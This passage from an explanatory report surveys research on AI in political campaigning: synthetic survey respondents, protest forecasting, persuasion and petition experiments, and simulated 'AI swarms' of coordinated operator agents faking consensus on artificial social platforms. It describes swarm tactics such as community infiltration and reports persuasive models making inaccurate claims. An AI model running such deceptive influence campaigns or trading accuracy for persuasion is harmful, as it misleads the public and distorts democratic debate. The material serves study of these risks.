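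Consultations have the same weakness, since people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport warns that the share of responses mentioning a theme is not the share of the public holding that view, and its internal guidance recommends phrases like "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. An organised campaign can also produce many of the responses, which is evidence of the organisers' effort but not of how many other people agree.

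### Asking simulated residents

A language model could also answer on behalf of the silent 90,000. The researcher describes a person, perhaps a 45-year-old care worker who rents her home, and the model fills in a questionnaire as that person. Simulated people used this way, in place of surveying a real population, are called synthetic respondents.

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that survey answers simulated by language models reproduced patterns of opinion in American election surveys. But Shibani Santurkar and colleagues soon found that models' opinions were closer to those of some demographic groups than others. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date the prompt was run.

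Research has supported both the hopes and the doubts about using models to simulate survey respondents. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey or the World Values Survey. When they asked the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice, the totals for the American questions were very close to the real ones.

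The predictions for individuals were much worse. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model matched it, and an ordinary regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%. None of the models, including the larger ones, beat the table on either set of questions.

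The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers they explained up to 67%. This would mislead an organiser deciding whom to approach first. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest views on a question, they picked the wrong group in at least half the cases.

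Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest why models can get totals right but individual answers wrong. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the synthetic and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave something close to the typical answer for each profile, whereas real people with the same profile differ widely. The correlation between a synthetic answer and the matching person's was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for a statistical prediction from the same profile. Asking the models again didn't help much, because their repeated answers to the same profile varied far less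 than real people's answers do.

Better models have not solved the problem so far. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares 47 language models on a test of how closely synthetic answers resemble human ones, and in most product lines the newest release scored below the one before it. A statistical model fitted to other people's real answers did as well as the best language model. Adding personal detail doesn't reliably help either. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that it improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. Several of these researchers work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells synthetic research, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They also point out that a survey may get overall support for a data centre right but still not show who supports it, why, or whether they would sign a petition.

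Models do better on reputations that people have written about at length. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, asked three models to compare US federal agencies two at a time and say which one people perceive as more liberal. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of federal executives. But researchers published the survey scores years before the models came out, so the models may have learned them. People have also written much more about agencies like the Environmental Protection Agency than about local issues like a town's bus contract.

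Typical answers are the least useful kind for finding a latent local grievance. Two towns with the same mix of ages, jobs and incomes would get nearly the same synthetic survey results, even if the buses ran on time in one and late in the other. A simulated care worker may well complain about public transport in either town, because care workers often do. To identify a particular town's grievances, the model would need information from that town, such as posts, timetables or a real survey.

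### Forecasting protests

If text reveals grievances early enough, researchers should be able to use it to predict protests. EMBERS, a system built by a team led from Virginia Tech for a US intelligence research programme, began issuing automatic warnings of civil unrest in Latin America in 2012. It drew on tweets, news, blogs and other public sources, and outside evaluators compared its warnings with events that newspapers later reported. Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues published the results in 2014 in "'Beating the news' with EMBERS: Forecasting Civil Unrest using Open Source Indicators". The system warned of many events before they appeared in the news.

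EMBERS combined several forecasting methods. One searched for announcements of future protests and extracted the date and place. This is a sensible way to predict a protest, but somebody has already organised around the grievance by the time the announcement appears. Other methods looked for unusual patterns in what people were writing, which comes closer to detecting a grievance before anyone has called a protest. Even these methods had to do better than predicting a protest every week, which is usually right in a capital city that has one most weeks.

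Some later work with language models concerns protests that have already happened. In *LLVMs4Protest*, Zhang (2023) trained a model to tell newspaper articles about protests from other articles, and reports an accuracy above 94%. The protest articles came from the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1995, and the others came from sections such as sport, book reviews and obituaries. These two kinds of article are not very hard to tell apart, and only about 31% of the articles concerned a protest, so always answering "no protest" would have been right about 69% of the time. The work is useful for forecasting mainly because it can produce a long record of protests to check predictions against.

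A current language model would be an obvious replacement for EMBERS, but it is hard to test on past protests because it may have learned about them in training. A fair test would use events from after its training data ends and score unannounced protests separately. Even a good score would not mean that the model could have started any of the protests, since a forecaster can succeed by detecting what organisers are already doing.

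### Complaints that nobody has named

Part of what consultation tools do resembles discovery. Before they can label responses by theme, they have to list the themes, which means finding complaints that many people have made separately and in different words.

In the Department for Transport's blind test, researchers listed 165 themes across 11 questions, and the tool found 124 of them, or 75%. The share ranged from 57% to 85% depending on the question. About half of the themes the tool proposed matched none on the researchers' lists. The researchers may have overlooked some of these or thought them too minor to include, and the tool may have made some up, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations. This is a serious limitation for finding latent grievances, because the test would count a real complaint that every human reader had missed as an error, just like an invented one.

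Mistakes also build up when a tool both lists the themes and marks responses with them, because it can't mark a theme it left off the list. The department describes a 2024 study by John Francis and colleagues in which models marked responses using themes that a model had drawn up. The best F1 score against a fully human analysis was 0.45.

Rare complaints are the hardest to check. The transport tool produces a separate list of points that only a few people make but that may matter for policy. In live use, it had already found 90% of the 749 such points on the officials' final lists. But the officials started from the tool's list and read only a random sample of the responses. An official who reads 200 responses has about an 18% chance of seeing a complaint that appears in one response in a thousand. A complaint that both the tool and the officials missed would probably not be counted, so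 the 90% figure may be too high.

The Scottish evaluation shows one way small complaints go uncounted. Both Consult and its reviewers could mark a response "Other" when it gave a reason that was not on the list. Makinson and colleagues report that the reviewers did this 793 times and the tool 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed the label "No Reason Given", which the tool had applied even though the response gave an unlisted reason.

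When the reviewers looked at these responses again, they often felt that the tool had covered them in a longer list, before it condensed its themes. So the tool had identified many of the complaints and then dropped them when it shortened the list. In the benefits consultation, where officials chose the themes from a long list, reviewers found an unlisted theme in only 4.5% of responses. An organiser looking for complaints that others have missed would do better to read the long list than the condensed one.

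These results are fairly good evidence that models can collect complaints that people have voiced separately, as the bus passengers have. In a consultation, though, the government has already chosen the subject and asked people for their reasons. Nobody has asked the passengers about buses. The care worker has posted about her pay, the father about football and the pensioner about the hospital, so a tool that groups complaints by topic would probably put them under three headings. To connect them, a model might have to compare the times in the posts with the timetable. A capable model might be able to do this, but neither the consultation tests nor the studies of political alignment and populism measure whether it can.

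Grievances that people avoid writing down are even harder for models to detect. Synthetic respondents don't solve this problem, because they give the typical answer for a given profile, which may be the answer people give in public to stay out of trouble. A model could design a list experiment like the one in Hong Kong and analyse the results, but somebody would still have to persuade residents to take part.

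## Experiments on people: whether AI messages change opinions and actions

An organiser who has found a grievance still has to convince people that someone could fix it, and then get them to act. Language models are very good at convincing people, at least those who have agreed to listen. They can also get people to sign petitions and give money. None of the main experiments measured whether a model can get people to attend a meeting.

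### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and each person rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

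On average, participants moved about 9 points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no such conversation. That average could mean that everyone shifted by 9 points, or that a third shifted by 27 and the rest didn't move. Reading a 200-word message from a model also changed opinions, but a conversation with GPT-4o changed them 41% more, and one with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

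Hause Lin and colleagues published similar experiments, about candidates instead of issues, in *Nature* in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports another double-digit effect in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that about a third of the effect in the US presidential experiment lasted a month.

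Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, which may be why their views changed so little. Nobody has campaigned on a latent grievance, and few people will have firm views about who is to blame for it, so it is perhaps closer to the Massachusetts proposal.

Some participants also changed their stated voting intention. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that David Rand, a senior author of both studies, put the share at about one in 10 in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the US. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the social scientist Lisa Argyle says the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

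### More facts, and more false ones

Bigger models were more persuasive in the UK experiments, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The training that companies add afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computer, where no company could refuse the request, but the second model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

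The researchers tried eight kinds of instruction. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (a patient conversation about the listener's experiences), did worse than the simple instruction. These results fit a little awkwardly with framing theory, which suggests that the choice of frame matters a great deal. But facts can also frame an issue, since facts about a bus contract, for example, can point to a culprit and a remedy.

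Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. As Waldron notes, Lin's team also found that their model became much less persuasive when they prevented it from using facts.

If the quantity of information explains why models persuade, people should lose to them mainly because people type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing models with human persuaders. Participants in the UK chatted by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

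| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The researchers tested 275 people on these issues before the canvassers joined, and none did better than the models by more than chance could explain. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters.

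This kind of persuasion can make the models' claims less accurate. Across the 2025 UK experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

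The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suggests in Science News that a model required to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. In all three countries, Lin's chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

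Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Residents might be better at spotting false claims about a local grievance, because passengers know whether the 19:40 bus came and the bus company would have good reason to publicise a campaign's mistakes.

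### Whether it helps to know the listener

A model that can find a group's grievance could also tailor its messages to that group, but experiments have not consistently shown that tailoring helps.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages in real time using information about each participant. The messages changed opinions, but no more than untailored messages from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got the same result in two US experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on schools (1,819 people). GPT-4 received each person's age, sex, religion, job, party and other details, and argued against the person's existing view. Tailored and generic messages both moved opinions by roughly 2.5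 to 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between the two types. Short conversations were no more persuasive than a single message, unlike in the UK experiments.

In the largest test, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages and found an average gain of 0.43 points. No method produced a gain of more than 1 point in any of the studies.

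Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a much larger benefit. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a person who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human. Human opponents gained nothing from it.

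The format may explain part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A message that short can't hold twenty facts, so choosing the right argument for the listener may matter more. Chance may also have contributed. Only 150 people debated the version of GPT-4 with personal data, and the plausible range for its advantage over a human ran from 26% to 161%. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the advantage was not statistically significant.

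Other positive results depend on what the tailored message is compared with. In one experiment from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants gave higher ratings to messages that matched their political ideology. They also said they would donate more to a politician who used such messages, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were. But the experiment compared messages written for liberals with messages written for conservatives. A liberal may prefer the liberal version to the conservative one without preferring it to a good message written for everybody. People can also like a message more without being persuaded by it, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out.

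*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compares matched and mismatched charity appeals with generic ones in two studies. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages therefore combines the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. An organiser could easily get the match wrong. Simulated survey answers often pointed Chen and colleagues to the wrong group, so an organiser who used them to choose audiences might do better to send everyone the same leaflet.

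The evidence is still fairly limited. Most studies of persuasion by language models use one message for everybody, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts caution that their own result doesn't prove tailoring can't work, because they tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

Most of these experiments tailored messages to what kind of person the listener was, rather than to what the listener was angry about. One of the three methods in the UK experiments came closer by giving the model the participant's own written explanation of their view, but even this added less than a point. However, a model can often learn such things by asking during a conversation, so the supposedly untailored conversations may have been partly tailored by the end.

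In all of these studies the researchers also chose the issue. Nobody tested whether the care worker is more likely to support a campaign about evening buses than one about potholes, although knowing a grievance would presumably help most in choosing the issue. Finding the right issue may help an organiser a lot, even if adapting the wording to each resident does not.

### From agreeing to signing

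People can agree with a message without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking to a model. Two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK used real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, child poverty and the protection of trees. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, and compared them with a control group that had talked to a model about something non-political.

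The conversations lasted about seven minutes. They raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but it also changed the instructions and some of the petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that models improved.

The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to a model about the petition gave an average of 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Clicking was the most tedious task the researchers set, but it still took much less effort than attending an evening meeting.

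Hackenburg and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. The canvassers had to type, so the result doesn't show how they would have done in person.

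### Changing minds and moving supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared different versions of their conversations and found no significant correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 in the first petition experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 in the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies. A strong correlation would have let researchers use the hundreds of existing opinion results to predict action.

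So few data points can't rule out a moderate relationship. A correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant with 15 versions, and about 0.71 with eight. But the comparison was sensitive enough to find a strong relationship. The more participants felt they had learned from a version of the conversation, the more it changed their opinions, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. How much they felt they had learned had no such relationship with signing.

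Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the model choose among all the techniques, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Having the conversation at all therefore made much more difference than which strategy the model used. These comparisons are between versions of the conversation, so we can't tell from them whether the people who changed their minds were also the ones who signed.

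A chatbot's warmth may predict people's actions no better than opinion change does. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. These changes affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much people gave.

The petition experiments also suggest why the effects on opinion and action didn't match. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Opponents may need new information to change their minds, whereas supporters may need only a prompt and an easy way to act.

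The care worker, the father and the pensioner already agree that the buses should run on time, but none of them has done anything about it. The result suggests that a model could get more action from residents like them than from residents who think the buses are fine. Finding a widely shared latent grievance also becomes more valuable, because a campaign about a complaint few people share will have few such supporters to prompt.

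### What lasts

A movement needs people who return after the first attempt fails, but the effects in these experiments mostly faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their earlier studies for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the charity study another £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to Claude or to a canvasser were no longer detectably more generous than the other participants.

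Measuring the effect of one conversation ten months later is a rather severe test, since real organisers talk to people repeatedly. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but these experiments didn't test them. A participant who signs a petition alone at a computer also forms none of the ties that seem to have brought the Hong Kong students back to a second march.

The Hong Kong researchers did record who marched, but their students had not received arguments from a language model. In a comparable test, a language model would invite randomly chosen residents to a real public meeting, and researchers would record who came to that meeting and to the next one.

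### Letters to legislators

A campaign can also try to influence officials directly, by making a few people look like many constituents. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could do this. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they emailed about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote half of the letters and GPT-3 wrote the other half. Some leaned left and others right, and they covered gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

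Kreps and Kriner then compared how often legislators replied. The two reply rates differed by only 2 percentage points overall and did not differ on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

A reply is only indirect evidence that a legislator's staff believed a letter was genuine. They might send a standard answer to a letter they suspected, or ignore one they found convincing. The experiment therefore shows that offices treated the two kinds of letter similarly, but not that nobody could tell them apart. Each legislator also received only four or five letters on average, too few to look like a campaign. Several hundred letters about one bus contract in the same week would probably attract more attention, whoever wrote them.

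GPT-3 is now very old, and the researchers had to train it on the students' letters before it could write suitable ones. A current model needs only a short instruction and can give every letter its own voice and local detail, so the quality of the writing is a much poorer clue to whether AI wrote it than it was in 2020. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people correctly identified GPT-4 about three times in four, but it was replying to them live and the researchers had asked them to guess. Legislators' staff have also had several years to become suspicious of polished letters from strangers, and they can still check whether the sender lives in the district, for instance by calling. If AI letters lead them to trust all letters less, the real passengers will also find it harder to be heard.

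### Outside a paid survey

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to read or chat. A campaign has to find people on the street or on their phones, and most of them will prefer to do something else. Rand, quoted by Waldron, says that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is a high bar. In the petition experiments, the choice of technique made so little difference that Hackenburg and colleagues think reaching people may be the main obstacle to using AI this way.

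A message with a small effect can gain more signatures than one with a large effect if it reaches enough people. Suppose that 5,000 residents dislike the late buses. If 2% of them agree to a seven-minute conversation that raises the signing rate by 20 percentage points, the campaign gains about 20 signatures. A leaflet that reaches 4,000 of them and raises the rate by only 1 point gains about 40.

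The experiments also differed in what participants knew about their partner. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them. Their views still shifted, so openly using a chatbot needn't ruin a campaign. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. These results don't show how residents would react if they learned halfway through that a rival coach firm was paying for the chatbot. Some might feel cheated and leave, while others might stay because they still want punctual buses.

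In most of the experiments, only one side made its case. A real opponent would respond, and Vargiu and Nai point out that many contrasting messages compete for attention in real politics. Lin's chatbots moved people in both directions, so two campaigns with equally good models might cancel out much of each other's effect. A campaign on a latent grievance could have an early advantage because nobody has prepared the opposing case. The advantage would end when the bus company noticed the campaign, which could be well before the March meeting.

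The people and models in these conversations were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that models may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts, and note that messages between friends can be unusually effective.

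## Simulations: AI agents running campaigns in artificial populations

A chatbot can change a resident's mind by arguing with her one-on-one, but whether she joins a movement also depends on what she thinks her neighbours believe. If the care worker opens the neighbourhood group and finds complaints about the buses from two hundred accounts, she may conclude that the town agrees with her, even if one operator runs them all. Researchers can't ethically deceive a real town for months to see how people respond, so several teams have built artificial populations in which language models play both the campaigners and the people they try to influence.

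### The swarm argument

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues, sets out the best-known version of this worry. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) mostly repeat a slogan until the platform's ranking software promotes it. A swarm could place one persona among the football parents and another among the pensioners, and have them chat about football and gardening for weeks before mentioning the buses.

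The aim would be synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement created by accounts under common control. It would work because people treat other people's opinions as evidence. If ten neighbours separately conclude that the council is to blame, that is stronger evidence than one neighbour's opinion. Ten accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one neighbour, but a reader who can't see the operator will count them as ten people. Some readers then repeat the view, so part of the agreement becomes real. In an announcement from his university, City St George's, co-author Andrea Baronchelli describes this as a shift from persuading people to manipulating what they think is normal.

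Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could tip people into action, perhaps from the edges of a social network, where early mobilisation often begins. A swarm's invented residents resemble the invented name on Granovetter's list, but they can also answer questions.

### Evidence and forecasts

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims", but they cite evidence for several parts of the argument. Language models can write persuasive text and have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that future language models will learn from them.

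Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, also cite a Russia-linked bot farm that the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. The farm used AI and had 968 accounts on X posing as Americans. Filippo Menczer, another of the 22, describes an earlier case in an article that Stuff (2026) reprinted. In mid-2023 his team found more than a thousand accounts on X that used ChatGPT to chat with each other and with real users, which fooled the recommendation software into showing their posts more widely. The team spotted them because the operators had failed to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused a request. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency scams rather than a political cause.

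None of these cases is a swarm in the full sense. No one has yet shown thousands of personas that coordinate themselves, run millions of small experiments on their audience and settle into communities for years, or a synthetic consensus that changes what a real community believes. These are still forecasts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes many accounts run by people with the help of generative AI as an AI-assisted operation, and as a swarm only if the agents act with some autonomy. Two of the co-authors suggest that the change has already begun. Menczer writes that the tactics already seem to be in use, and *AI-Powered Disinformation Swarms Are Coming for Democracy* quotes Jonas Kunst as saying that new technology has made "the classic bot approach outdated".

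The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which Schroeder and colleagues cite themselves, gives some reason for scepticism. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues treat the campaign as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency produced plenty of posts and still lacked a wide audience, a problem that automating the writing doesn't obviously solve. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents would win an audience by joining communities and gaining followers there. The support for this comes largely from a simulation by Menczer's own group, in which infiltrating a community was by far the most effective tactic.

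The evidence on tipping points also comes from a setting unlike politics. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which people in small online groups had to agree on a name for a face. A committed minority of about a quarter of the group could get everyone else to switch to a different name. Reaching that share in a town would require a great many invented residents, and switching names takes little effort, whereas attending the March meeting takes an evening. In a higher-stakes case in Hong Kong, students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march became less likely to march themselves.

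People may also adapt. If residents suspect that half the accounts in the neighbourhood group are fake, they will be less swayed by two hundred angry posts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that growing scepticism and a move to smaller groups could limit the harm, and that platforms have a commercial reason to act before their users leave.

### Ten operators and forty users

It is easier to test whether AI agents can coordinate without a human telling each one what to do than whether they can sway a town. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) placed 50 agents on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign's politics and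 half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw a feed and could post, comment, re-share or follow.

The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the third and most organised condition, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy.

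The table gives the main results. Density is the share of possible links between operators that formed through comments and re-shares. Reciprocity measures how often those links ran both ways.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Deliberated together | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | Not applicable |
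| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not applicable |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Not applicable |
| Similarity of the posts they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Positive tone of comments within the group | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | Not applicable |

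Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as deliberating with them. The operators' networks were equally dense in the two conditions. But ten operators have only 90 possible links, counting each direction separately, and those who knew their teammates had already formed about 80, so deliberation had little room to add more, as the researchers acknowledge. Deliberation mattered more on measures that had more room to rise. Knowing teammates accounted for less than half of the total rise in the overlap of re-shared posts, and about three fifths of the rise in re-shares by ordinary users.

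The instructions create a second difficulty. The main text stresses that no operator received explicit guidelines on coordination, but according to the appendix, the instructions for the teammate condition included both the list of teammates' names and explicit directions to coordinate. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them.

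Operators who didn't know their teammates still gave 82% of their re-shares to each other. The hashtag probably explains much of this. Only operators had it at the start and all of them wanted to spread it, so an operator looking for something to re-share would soon find another operator's post. Agents with a common goal may therefore look organised without having a plan.

The effect on the ordinary users was more modest. Sympathisers picked up the hashtag quickly, more than 80% of them after seeing ten or fewer operator posts that contained it, while opponents took longer. Better coordination brought the operators more re-shares but not more comments or a more varied audience. Orlando and colleagues caution that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. Llama 3.3 70B played every part, so the operators were trying to influence users run by the same model.

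### A thousand operators and ten thousand civilians

A much larger simulation appeared in August 2026 in *IO Factory*, by Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, including Schroeder, Cha and Kunst. It covers a whole campaign on an artificial social media platform. "Civilians" are the audience, "operators" run public accounts for the campaign, and a "manager" sends the operators private guidance but never posts. The campaign has ten phases, which include studying the population, drafting messages, publishing and spreading them, and revising the approach. The model Gemma 4 31B chose the agents' actions and wrote their posts.

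Artificial populations can change their views without a campaign, so each campaign run was paired with a baseline run that started with the same civilians and rules but had no operators or manager. The two main designs had 13 pairs each. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operators. The campaign was meant to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects in one design, and to lower trust in public institutions in the other.

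The main result is the "directional lift", which measures how much further the campaign moved civilians towards its target than the baseline did. For an attitude with values from 0 to 10, it is

lift = q × [(campaign end − campaign start) − (baseline end − baseline start)],

where each entry is the average over all civilians, and q is 1 if the campaign wants to raise the attitude and −1 if it wants to lower it. Suppose that average trust in institutions starts at 5 in both runs and ends at 4.5 with the campaign and 4.836 without it. The change is −0.5 with the campaign and −0.164 without it, so the lift is 0.336.

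| Target | Lift on the 0 to 10 scale | Share of measured exposures that changed the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three lifts were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. With only 13 pairs, a value that low means opinions moved further in the campaign run than in its baseline in all or nearly all pairs. The campaign therefore worked reliably on the simulated civilians, even if it moved them by only 1% to 3% of the scale. The campaign about public institutions had one target instead of two, different content and a larger number of measured exposures, so its larger lift doesn't show that distrust is easier to spread than trust.

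### What one post does to a civilian

In IO Factory, a post can't affect civilians until they come across it and the system records the exposure. A language model acting as a judge then rates the post, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a change of attitude:

change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

The system adds the change to the civilian's old value and limits the result to between 0 and 10. Olejnik and colleagues don't report their numerical weights, so the values in this table are illustrative.

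| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | How persuasive the judge finds the post | 0.5 |
| τ | How much the civilian trusts the source | 0.6 |
| u | How strongly this civilian responds to messages in general | 1 |
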